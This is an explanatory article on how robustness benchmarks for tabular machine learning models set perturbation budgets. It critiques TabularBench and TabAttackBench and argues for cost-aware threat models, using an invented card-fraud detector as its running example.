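# Realistic robustness benchmarks for tabular machine learning models

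## What does a robustness benchmark for a tabular model measure?

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how often deliberately altered inputs make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Its designers fix the inputs, the attack method and a limit on how far the attack may alter each input, so that research groups can compare their models under the same conditions. Researchers developed most of the procedure for image recognition and later applied it to models that work on tables, such as fraud detectors, credit scorers and network intrusion detectors.

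Tabular data are records made of named fields, or features, of different kinds. A numeric feature holds a quantity, and a categorical feature holds one of several labels with no natural order. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) contrasts such data with a picture, where every number represents the colour of a pixel. In a table, separate columns may hold a person's salary, age and marital status.

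Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which assign a record to one of a few classes. A fraud detector with two classes typically computes a score between 0 and 1 and predicts fraud when the score passes a threshold, often one half. To change the prediction, an attacker only has to push the score across that threshold.

Take an invented example, a bank's card-fraud detector that sorts payments into "legitimate" and "fraudulent" on the basis of four fields.

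| Field (invented example) | Kind | Possible values | One payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction amount | numeric | $0 to $10,000 | $200 |
| Account age | numeric | 0 to 3,650 days | 365 days |
| Device type | categorical | Android phone, iPhone, desktop computer | Android phone |
| Risk score, set by the bank | numeric | 0 to 100 | 40 |

### The attack and the threat model

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its data during training. According to the report, researchers demonstrated evasion against simple spam filters in 2004, before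 the present interest in neural networks.

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, divides goals into two types. Untargeted attacks aim for any wrong class, and targeted attacks aim for a particular one. This distinction matters less when there are only two classes, because each record then has only one wrong answer. The attacker's choice of starting records still matters, because a card thief wants a fraudulent payment to pass as legitimate and has no use for making a legitimate payment look fraudulent.

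An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has its full design and parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider can do to a bank, but many benchmarks assume white-box access because it approximates the worst case. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) gives that reason for testing white-box attacks, and adds that researchers developed most leading attack methods under the same assumption.

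A benchmark lists the fields an attacker can change and the values permitted in each. It usually also limits the total change with a single number, the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). To apply this limit to a payment, the designers need a way to combine changes in dollars, days and device types into one total.

### Turning fields into comparable numbers

The usual first step is to rescale the fields. Many learning methods need this anyway: according to scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data*, the user guide of a common Python library, a feature whose variance is far larger than the others' can dominate training. Min-max scaling maps each numeric feature onto the range from 0 to 1:

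scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Min-max scaling turns an amount of $200 on a scale from $0 to $10,000 into 0.02, an account age of 365 days into 0.10, and a risk score of 40 into 0.40. Software normally takes the minimum and maximum from the training data, so values in later records can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In one of scikit-learn's examples, the training values run from −1 to 2, and a new value of 4 becomes about 1.67.

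Standardisation is the main alternative. It subtracts the feature's mean from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If payments at the invented bank average $100 with a standard deviation of $250, then $200 becomes 0.4. A change of 0.01 in the scaled amount is $100 after min-max scaling but $2.50 after standardisation, so a budget ε means little unless the benchmark also states the scaling.

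One-hot encoding turns a category into numbers by giving each possible value its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Android phone becomes (1, 0, 0) and iPhone becomes (0, 1, 0). If the devices were numbered 0, 1 and 2 instead, many models would treat an iPhone as halfway between an Android phone and a desktop computer. The four fields of the payment in the table become six numbers: 0.02, 0.10, 1, 0, 0 and 0.40.

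### Measuring the size of a change

Benchmarks then measure how far the altered record lies from the original. Three distances are common, all members of a family written Lp. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula, in which x is the original input, x′ the altered one and i runs over the columns:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

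With p = 1, the Lp distance is the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As p grows, it approaches the L∞ distance, which is the largest absolute change in any column.

Suppose a fraudster raises the payment from $200 to $500 and uses an account that is 511 days old instead of 365. After min-max scaling, the amount changes by 0.03 and the account age by 0.04.

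- L1 = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07
- L2 = √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05
- L∞ = max(0.03, 0.04) = 0.04

A category change, such as switching the device from Android to iPhone, alters exactly two positions in the one-hot encoding, as Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) note in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. Each position changes by 1, so the L1 distance is 2, the L2 distance about 1.41 and the L∞ distance 1, whichever two devices are involved. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) treats this as a basic defect of L2 for tables, since a numeric change can fool the same model at a far smaller distance.

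### The standard attack problem

With a distance and a budget in hand, the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Let y be the correct class of record x and f(x′) the model's output for the altered record. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct class. In the standard form that Kireev and colleagues set out, the attacker's task is to

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

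The attack searches all records within distance ε of the original for the one on which the model does worst, and succeeds if the model predicts the wrong class for that record. Under L∞, every column may change by up to ε at the same time. Under L1 and L2, ε limits the combined change across all columns. All three distances treat a unit of change in one scaled column as equal to a unit in any other. He and colleagues also test attacks that look for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, with no upper limit on its size.

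White-box attacks usually search with the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each column raises the loss fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every column by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

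Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves the record back to the nearest point inside it.

The limit has to apply to the distance from the original input, which is easy to get wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, examined the code behind a reported successful attack on an image defence that Fort had co-designed. In each round, the code applied the limit to the distance from the previous round's output instead. Over 20 rounds the changes grew to as much as 20 times the stated limit, and the team behind the attack acknowledged the mistake.

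On the fraud detector, one fast-gradient step with ε = 0.01 moves the amount by $100, the account age by 36.5 days and the risk score by one point. It also turns the device columns from (1, 0, 0) into something like (0.99, 0.01, 0.01), which doesn't correspond to any device. Silva and colleagues' tool can repair such a record by setting the highest of the three columns to 1 and the others to 0, which restores the Android phone after a step this small.

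### From attacks to scores

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked records that the model still classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacked records for which the attack achieves its goal. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered records that the model classifies correctly, is the baseline.

Suppose the detector classifies 900 of 1,000 payments correctly before any attack, and the attack then flips 300 of those 900. Clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is 33% if the testers count only the 900 payments the model initially classified correctly. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate do not add up to 100% here because they have different denominators. Dyrmishi and colleagues state that robust accuracy equals one minus the attack success rate only when the attack starts from correctly classified inputs alone. Readers comparing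 two papers therefore have to check which records were attacked in each.

Robust accuracy can be much lower than clean accuracy. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) recorded 69.5% clean accuracy and 7.9% robust accuracy for one credit-scoring network.

Strictly, a model is robust on a record only if it gives the correct class for every permitted alteration. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the best-known image benchmark, defines robust accuracy this way and explains that computing it exactly is generally infeasible. Benchmarks instead estimate it by running attacks. An attack can miss alterations that would cause an error, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The reported figure therefore depends on the chosen attack, distance, scaling and budget as well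 as on the model.

The budget also shapes the defences. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems, where θ stands for the model's parameters:

minimise over θ the average of [ max ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

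The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to do as well as possible on the worst records the attack can find. This can work well against the attack used in training. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the model learns to resist the changes that the budget permits, which may not be the changes a real attacker would make.

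### Why small distances suited images

The original argument for a small budget was based on the precision of digital images. These often store each pixel in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels of brightness and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not change its output when every pixel changes by less than the storage format can record. Their best-known demonstration used an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the image encoding.

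Later budgets were larger, and researchers justified them by what a person notices rather than by what a file can store. Mądry and colleagues chose the permitted changes to capture how similar images look to people. For two standard collections of small photographs, Croce and colleagues fixed ε at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. They took these thresholds from earlier work, and changes within them should leave the true class of every image the same. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after each pixel shifts by eight levels, so any change in the model's prediction is an error.

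Even for images this is an approximation. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance measures human perception perfectly. Fort showed a lecture audience two images altered within the standard 8/255 limit, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model. Two pictures and one audience are thin evidence, but they show that a change within that limit can alter what people see.

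The approximation works as well as it does for images because pixels share a unit, so one level of brightness means much the same anywhere in the picture, and because one viewer judges the whole. A table has no shared unit and no such viewer. Kireev and colleagues ask whether raising a payment from $200 to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and conclude that imperceptibility is ill-defined for tabular data. A small distance also does not guarantee that a record keeps its meaning. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, a loan applicant's status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one field differs, but the applicant is now a worse risk, and a rejection may be the right answer. *FraudBench* (2026) adds that fraud systems, unlike image classifiers, can often reject an invalid record before it reaches the model.

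Some research on tabular models still uses the image rule of limiting the size of a perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) applies a single L∞ budget of 0.05 to financial records on the grounds that this keeps them plausible, even though its threat model lists date of birth and account age among the fields an attacker cannot change.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) also limited the attacker to a maximum distance, but they argued that the distance should reflect the effort or cost of the manipulation. For a spammer, the limit might be the number of words that can change before the message loses its point. Kireev and colleagues report that after adversarial examples were discovered in computer vision, researchers largely stopped considering the attacker's cost and used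 mathematical distances instead.

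## How do existing benchmarks set the perturbation budget?

TabularBench compares tabular models and defences under one attack with an L2 budget. TabAttackBench compares five attacks on tabular models, three with an L∞ budget and two with no upper limit on perturbation size. Neither research group based its choice of ε on what an attacker can do or afford.

### TabularBench and its L2 budget

*TabularBench*, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, found only five public datasets that come from real applications, have two classes and include known rules linking the features. In the phishing data, for example, a hostname can't be longer than the web address it belongs to.

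| Dataset | Task | Records | Features | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | detecting botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| LCLD | credit scoring | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Malware | detecting malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| URL | detecting phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| WIDS | predicting survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

The paper's appendix counts slightly differently, with ten constraints for LCLD and 30 for WIDS.

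Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network on each dataset. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, a mechanism that learns which fields to weigh most heavily for a given record. RLN learns a separate penalty for each of the network's weights, STG learns which fields to leave out, and VIME pretrains on unlabelled records by reconstructing hidden values. They trained each network with and without adversarial training, using either no synthetic data or one of six kinds, which makes 70 combinations per dataset. Their public leaderboard opened with more than 200 results, and they invite other groups to submit models, attacks and datasets. The figures below come from the version presented at NeurIPS 2024, which has the same datasets and main results as their earlier preprint.

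The attack starts with a gradient search whose loss function penalises every constraint that the altered record breaks. If this search fails, an evolutionary search generates and selects altered records over 100 rounds, favouring those that fool the model, stay close to the original and respect the constraints. A record that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack. The testers attack only correctly classified records in the class that matters for the task, such as phishing addresses.

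The default budget is an L2 distance of 0.5, and further tests use 0.25, 1 and 5. Simonetto and colleagues explain that researchers had proposed several ways to measure whether a change to a table is imperceptible, but nobody had compared them or checked them against human judgement. With no clear reason to prefer any of them, the team used the well-established L2 distance, as an earlier paper on realistic attacks had done. They give no reason for choosing the value 0.5.

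The next table shows their main results without synthetic data. Each cell gives the clean accuracy and then the robust accuracy, in per cent, for only the class under attack.

| Dataset and training | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU, ordinary | 95.3 / 95.3 | 97.8 / 94.1 | 95.1 / 40.8 | 95.3 / 95.3 | 96.0 / 0.0 |
| CTU, adversarial | 95.3 / 95.3 | 97.3 / 97.1 | 95.1 / 94.0 | 95.1 / 95.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
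| LCLD, ordinary | 69.5 / 7.9 | 68.3 / 0.0 | 67.0 / 2.4 | 66.4 / 53.6 | 67.4 / 0.4 |
| LCLD, adversarial | 73.9 / 70.3 | 69.5 / 63.0 | 65.5 / 10.4 | 15.6 / 12.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Malware, ordinary | 95.0 / 94.0 | 95.0 / 94.0 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 93.0 / 93.0 | 99.0 / 97.0 |
| Malware, adversarial | 95.0 / 95.0 | 96.0 / 96.0 | 92.0 / 92.0 | 93.0 / 93.0 | 99.0 / 99.0 |
| URL, ordinary | 93.6 / 8.9 | 94.4 / 10.8 | 92.5 / 49.5 | 93.3 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 11.0 |
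| URL, adversarial | 93.9 / 56.7 | 95.2 / 56.2 | 93.4 / 69.8 | 94.3 / 90.0 | 99.5 / 91.8 |
| WIDS, ordinary | 75.5 / 45.9 | 77.5 / 60.9 | 72.3 / 50.3 | 77.7 / 50.3 | 79.8 / 5.3 |
| WIDS, adversarial | 77.3 / 65.1 | 78.0 / 66.6 | 72.1 / 52.1 | 62.6 / 45.2 | 98.4 / 58.4 |

For the ordinary STG network on WIDS, the appendix of the preprint gives a robust accuracy of 63.8% instead of 50.3%.

Networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ widely under attack. On the phishing data, the five ordinary networks score between 92.5% and 94.4% before the attack and between 8.9% and 58.0% after it. Adversarial training usually helps, for example by raising TabTransformer's score on credit scoring from 7.9% to 70.3%. The paper states that it helps in all cases, but the table has exceptions. STG falls from 53.6% to 12.1% on credit scoring because its clean accuracy on the attacked class collapses.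 High scores can also mislead. TabNet scores 98.4% on WIDS, but its accuracy over both classes is only 10.4% because it puts almost every patient in the class under attack.

A larger budget can separate defences that look similar at ε = 0.5. When ε was raised to 5 on the phishing data, the robust accuracy of TabNet with adversarial training alone dropped to 0%, while the best version that also used synthetic data stayed above 40%.

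### TabAttackBench and its grid of budgets

TabAttackBench (He et al., journal version published online in November 2025) compares attacks on eleven datasets. Three mix numeric and categorical fields: Adult (census records), COMPAS (criminal justice) and Electricity. The other eight are purely numeric, with between five fields (phoneme, a speech dataset) and 50 (MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset). They include two collections of wine ratings and one of breast tumours. For several of these datasets, such as the wine ratings, hardly anyone has a motive to evade the model, so there is no attacker whose limits could inform the budget.

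The four models are logistic regression, a plain neural network, TabTransformer and a related network called FT-Transformer. Three of the five attacks have an L∞ budget:

- the fast gradient sign method (FGSM);
- the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes ten FGSM steps at a tenth of the size;
- projected gradient descent (PGD), which does the same from a random starting point within the budget.

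DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) look for the smallest L2 change to a record that makes the model misclassify it. DeepFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the record, steps to the nearest point across it, and repeats until the prediction changes. C&W minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty that applies until the model misclassifies the record. Random noise is a baseline.

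All numeric fields are min-max scaled, and all categorical fields are one-hot encoded. The budget ε takes seven values: 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.

To compare how subtle the attacks were, He et al. needed one perturbation budget (ε) per attack in their preprint. They found the ε at which the success rate levelled off for every combination of attack, model and dataset, then took the most common value for each attack. This was 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD.

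This procedure sets the budget to whatever the attack needs. The levelling-off point was 0.07 for Higgs, another particle-physics dataset, and 1 for the plain network on Adult. On min-max scaled data, an L∞ budget of 1 is effectively no limit, because every column can take any value from 0 to 1. A successful attack at that budget shows only that the model predicts a different class somewhere within the ranges of the fields.

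### Four measures of subtlety

TabAttackBench also scores each attack on how well its changes would escape notice. He and colleagues use four measures, each of which implies a different observer, and average each measure over all the records. In the formulas, x is the original record, x′ is the altered record, and d is the number of columns after encoding.

**Proximity** is the L2 distance between the original and perturbed records, ‖x′ − x‖₂. It matters to an observer who has both records and compares them, but a bank checking a card payment normally sees only the payment that arrives.

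**Sparsity** is the share of columns that changed:

(1/d) · Σⱼ 1[x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ]

The bracket equals 1 if a column changed and 0 otherwise. The implied observer also has both versions, compares them field by field and counts every difference equally, so raising a payment by $1 counts as much as raising it by $9,000.

**Deviation** is the share of altered records that are statistical outliers. It rests on the Mahalanobis distance from the dataset's mean μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the columns vary together:

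MD = √((x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) can distinguish a large payment from an old account, which may be ordinary, from the same payment from a week-old account, which is not. A record is an outlier when MD² exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This threshold is exact only for normally distributed data. The test implies an automated monitor that compares incoming records with past data, which is a plausible description of a bank's controls.

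This measure has two technical problems. First, the journal paper's formula for the outlier rate uses the original record x in place of μ, so it would measure the size of the change rather than how unusual the result is. Second, the one-hot columns of a field always sum to 1, so the covariance matrix of a mixed dataset has no ordinary inverse unless the software drops a column or applies some other correction.

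**Sensitivity** divides the change in each numeric field by that field's standard deviation σⱼ and adds up the results:

Σⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / σⱼ

Here the observer knows how much each field usually varies and notices when a stable one changes. The sum excludes categorical fields.

The measures can disagree completely. Take the invented bank from the previous section, with payments that have a standard deviation of $250.

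| Change to the payment | Proximity | Columns changed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount from $200 to $500 | 0.03 | 1 of 6 | 1.2 |
| Device from Android to iPhone | 1.41 | 2 of 6 | 0 |

The new device is 47 times as large a change as the extra $300 when measured by proximity, but no change when measured by sensitivity. None of the formulas is based on evidence of what fraud analysts or loan officers notice.

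The team then combines the four measures into one imperceptibility score with a harmonic mean, after bringing proximity and sensitivity onto a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 4 / (1/proximity + 1/sparsity + 1/deviation + 1/sensitivity)

Every measure falls as a change becomes subtler, so a low score is good. Combining the measures with a harmonic mean lets one very low value hide several high ones. In the preprint, He and colleagues justify the harmonic mean by its sensitivity to low values, which should expose a weakness on any single measure, but a weakness here is a high value. Suppose an attack changes every column and turns every record into an outlier, so two of its measures are 1, and its proximity is 0.5 and its sensitivity 0.02. Its score is 4 / (2 + 1 + 1 + 50), or about 0.07. An attack with 0.2 on all four measures scores 0.2 and ranks as less subtle.

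### Success rates and trade-offs

The journal version concludes that L∞ attacks succeed more often, while L2 attacks make more realistic changes. In the preprint's more detailed results, nearly every attack worked on Electricity, and even C&W came close to 100% success against three of the four models. On Adult and COMPAS, the L∞ attacks clearly outperformed DeepFool and C&W. The two transformer networks withstood higher values of ε than the simpler models, particularly on Adult. Random noise succeeded at most 65.9% of the time.

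On the breast cancer data, BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer fell from about 35% to almost nothing at the largest ε because the attack's steps had become too large. The drop disappeared when He and colleagues used smaller and more numerous steps. A larger budget permits every record that a smaller one permits, so increasing ε can't make the model harder to fool.

The difference in subtlety is plainest in the share of altered records that count as outliers. The ranges below run across the four models.

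| Dataset | FGSM, BIM and PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

The preprint ranks DeepFool as the best compromise, since most of its results combine high success with a low imperceptibility score. C&W's results fall into two groups, both subtle, but only one successful. Some of the results are subtle because C&W left the data unchanged. Against logistic regression on two datasets, it changed 0% of the columns. If the average imperceptibility score includes failed attacks, an attack can score better by leaving records unchanged.

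The preprint's proximity figures also need caution because they fit the separately tuned budgets in its appendix, not the common budget of 0.3. If no column moves by more than 0.3, a record with five columns can end up at most 0.3 × √5 = 0.67 from its starting point. But the reported average distance for PGD against logistic regression on the five-column phoneme data is 1.27. The appendix lists ε = 1 for PGD in this case.

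He et al. conclude that PGD tends to sacrifice proximity and that a model's architecture influences how far records move. On the breast cancer data, PGD moved records by 2.11 with a tuned budget of 1, while BIM moved them by 0.34 against the same network with a tuned budget of 0.1. On house_16H, a housing dataset, the L∞ attacks moved records by 0.91 to 0.95 for the two models with a tuned budget of 0.3, and by 0.29 to 0.36 for the two with a tuned budget of 0.1. The differences in budget alone could account for most of these gaps.

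### What ε means in dollars and days

After min-max scaling, an L∞ budget converts into real units with one multiplication:

largest change in a field = ε × (maximum − minimum)

For the invented bank, the values of ε in TabAttackBench translate as follows.

| ε | Transaction amount | Account age | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $100 | 36.5 days | 1 point |
| 0.03 | $300 | 109.5 days | 3 points |
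| 0.05 | $500 | 182.5 days | 5 points |
| 0.1 | $1,000 | 365 days | 10 points |
| 0.3 | $3,000 | 1,095 days | 30 points |
| 0.5 | $5,000 | 1,825 days | 50 points |
| 1 | $10,000 | 3,650 days | 100 points |

With ε = 0.1, the $200 payment can become anything from $0 to $1,200, the year-old account can become anything from brand new to two years old, and the bank's risk score can move from 40 to anywhere between 30 and 50. The attacker can make all three changes at once. At 0.3, the value TabAttackBench chose, the attacker can add three years to the account's age and $3,000 to the payment.

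With TabularBench's default L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could change the amount alone by $5,000, or spread the change evenly over the three numeric fields, changing them by about $2,890, 1,054 days and 29 points.

Changes that sound small in the abstract can look large in an actual record. He and colleagues illustrate a minor yet realistic change with a German loan application in which the amount nearly doubles, from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, the term rises from 24 to 31.3 months, and the applicant's age falls by more than five years, from 64 to 58.6.

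The conversion also depends on the recorded range of each field, which may not reflect what an attacker can do. If a typing error puts one payment of $1,000,000 into the training data, the amount ranges from $0 to $1,000,000, and ε = 0.1 allows a change of $100,000. Even ε = 0.01 allows $10,000, which covers every genuine payment. The permitted change grows even though the fraudster has no more money and nobody has decided to test against a stronger attacker. Simonetto and colleagues take the permitted range of each credit-scoring field from the extreme values in the training data, so an outlier there would widen the permitted values too.

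Other routine choices have similar effects. If the analysts cap amounts at $2,000 before scaling, the change allowed by ε = 0.1 shrinks to $200. If they take logarithms first, which is common for sums of money, the budget becomes a ratio instead of a fixed dollar amount. Suppose they use a base-10 logarithmic scale from $0 to $10,000, adding $1 to every amount so that zero has a logarithm. Then ε = 0.1 lets the $200 payment move between about $79 and $504, and a $5,000 payment could fall to about $1,990 or rise to the maximum.

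The change a budget allows also depends on the number of features, d. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over all features moves each one by 0.5/√d of its range. That is about 6% for the phishing data (63 features), 1.8% for the botnet data (756 features) and 0.3% for the malware data (24,222 features). An L∞ budget allows the same change per feature regardless of d, so the total L2 distance it permits grows with √d.

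The budget may also help explain why TabularBench's malware detectors look so robust. None of the ten networks in the table lost more than two percentage points on the malware dataset. Many of its features record which outside functions a program imports. If the data mark an import as 1 when present and 0 when absent, adding a single import is a change of 1, which is twice the default budget.

### What a distance budget does to categories

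When categorical fields are one-hot encoded, switching one field from one category to another gives an L2 distance of √2, or about 1.41. Switching k fields gives a distance of √(2k), so an L2 budget of ε allows at most ε²/2 switches, rounded down. An L∞ budget below 1 allows no complete switch, while a budget of 1 allows every field to switch at once.

A benchmark with an L2 budget below √2 can either require valid categories, which prevents the attacker from ever changing the device, or allow fractional values in the device columns. Moving a share t from Android to iPhone changes the columns from (1, 0, 0) to (1 − t, t, 0), an L2 distance of t√2. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can reach about (0.65, 0.35, 0), a device that is roughly two-thirds Android and one-third iPhone.

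The effect of rounding to the highest column depends on the budget. Android remains the highest until t passes one half, at a distance of about 0.71, so with a smaller budget rounding always restores the original device. With a budget between 0.71 and 1.41, a fractional record can be within the budget but round to an iPhone, which is outside it. Whether the attack counts as a success then depends on whether the software checks the distance before or after rounding.

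TabularBench takes the strict option because its attack must respect each feature's type. Simonetto and colleagues one-hot encode the categorical fields of the credit data, which expands the 28 features to 47 columns. Measured on those columns, the budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 rule out every category change, and the budget of 5 allows up to twelve. A score at the default budget would then not measure robustness to an applicant giving a different purpose for the loan.

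TabAttackBench also uses one-hot encoding, and only the largest of its seven L∞ budgets permits a complete switch from one category to another. The journal version requires changes to categorical fields to be valid substitutions, but the preprint's results are hard to reconcile with this. Against the neural networks, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W altered almost none of the categorical columns, but PGD altered about half of them on all three mixed datasets. Adult has eight categorical fields encoded in 99 columns. A valid substitution changes two columns, so switching all eight fields would change 16 columns, or 16%. The corresponding maximum is 32% for COMPAS and 29% for Electricity. PGD's results must therefore include records with fractional or multiple categories in a single field.

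He et al. suggest that PGD's projection step helps it handle categorical data. A simpler explanation is PGD's random starting point, which shifts every column up or down. If the software resets negative values to 0, about half the columns that began at 0 will end up changed, whether or not the change helps the attack.

The distance for the same switch depends on the encoding. If the bank numbered its device types instead, going from Android to iPhone would be a change of only 0.5 after min-max scaling. The preprint lists six earlier papers on tabular attacks, which variously dropped the categorical fields, numbered them, one-hot encoded them, or divided the numeric fields into categories as well.

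As a possible replacement for Lp distances, He and colleagues point to Gower's distance, a 1971 measure for data of mixed types. In its basic form, it counts a numeric difference as a fraction of the field's range and any category mismatch as 1. It therefore doesn't depend on one-hot columns, but it counts a different phone the same as raising a payment from $0 to $10,000. They also acknowledge that their study treats all features as contributing equally, much as image research treats pixels, and call for work on attacks that can change some features more than others.

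## Why does an equal budget for every feature misrepresent the threat?

An equal per-feature budget counts a unit of change the same in every scaled feature, so it describes a real attacker only if that unit takes the same effort in each one. If some features are harder to change than others, and attackers prefer the easier changes, then an equal budget allows changes that no attacker could make while ruling out some that any attacker could.

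### Features differ in cost, and attackers prefer cheap changes

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from computer security. A spammer pays less for a new domain name than for a new server. The direction of a change also matters, because removing a digital signature from a malicious program is easier than adding one from Microsoft. No Lp distance can express this difference, because Lp distances give the same value to an increase and a decrease of the same size.

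Changing a feature can hurt an attacker even when the change costs no money. A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency in its visitors' browsers could evade a detector by removing the mining function, but it would then earn nothing. A Twitter account that posts more than 99% of users do is easier to catch.

Chen and colleagues rated the cost of raising and lowering 25 features of links posted on Twitter as negligible, low, medium or high. For every feature, they gave raising and lowering different ratings. An equal budget would treat all 50 changes as equally hard. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured prices.

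As for the second premise, Chen and colleagues note that attackers trying to escape blocklists prefer registering new domains to renting new servers because domains cost less. Attackers don't have to calculate perfectly for the premise to hold, as long as they avoid paying $1,000 for something they can get for $5.

If a fraudster in the invented bank example can make an Android phone look like an iPhone for $5, an L∞ budget of 0.1 has the following effects.

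| Field (invented example) | What a change takes | What ε = 0.1 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction amount | nothing up front, but a smaller payment brings in less | up to $1,000 either way |
| Account age | buying someone else's account | up to 365 days either way |
| Device type | $5 | no switch |
| Risk score | impossible, because the bank sets it | up to 10 points either way |

Suppose the detector would pass the fraudulent payment if the payment's risk score fell from 40 to 35, or if the device were an iPhone. The benchmark finds the score change and counts it as a successful attack, although nobody can carry it out. If the bank then retrains the detector to ignore the score, the benchmark may count the payment as safe, even though switching the device to an iPhone for $5 still gets it through.

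No value of ε corrects both errors. Allowing the device switch requires ε = 1, which also lets the attacker change the risk score to any value. Only ε = 0 keeps the risk score fixed, but it also prevents changes to every other field. Listing the risk score as unchangeable removes the impossible attack, but the remaining fields still get equal budgets.

Recent work still has these problems. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) runs five attacks with L∞ budgets on phishing and network-intrusion data and enforces no rules about which records are valid. It acknowledges that some network fields follow from others, so an altered record may describe traffic that no real connection could generate. Silva and colleagues give less weight to attacks that move a record too far, and they set the threshold at

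2C + Σⱼ |median of numeric feature j|,

where C is the number of categorical features. Each valid category change adds 2 to the distance. A switch that costs the attacker $5 therefore counts the same as one that costs $5,000, and an attack that changes only categories can switch every categorical field without passing the threshold.

### An equal budget can rank models in the wrong order

Ignoring costs can also make the weaker of two models look stronger. For example, suppose two linear models each multiply every feature by a weight and add up the results. The prediction flips when this score crosses a threshold, and the margin m is the distance from a record's score to the threshold. Let m be 1 for both models. Changing feature 1 costs $10 per scaled unit, and changing feature 2 costs $1,000.

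| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (4, 1) | (1, 5) |
| L∞ distance to a flip | 1/(4 + 1) = 0.20 | 1/(1 + 5) = 0.167 |
| L2 distance to a flip | 1/√17 = 0.243 | 1/√26 = 0.196 |
| L1 distance to a flip | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Flip using feature 1 alone | $10 × 1/4 = $2.50 | $10 × 1/1 = $10 |
| Flip using feature 2 alone | $1,000 × 1/1 = $1,000 | $1,000 × 1/5 = $200 |

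A looks safer by all three distances, but the cheapest flip costs $2.50 for A and $10 for B. In a benchmark with an L∞ budget of 0.18, A would withstand the attack and B wouldn't. An attacker with $5 would get past A but not B.

For any linear model with weights wᵢ, the two measures are

smallest Lp distance to a flip = m / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

cheapest flip = m × minᵢ (cᵢ / |wᵢ|), where cᵢ is the cost per unit of feature i.

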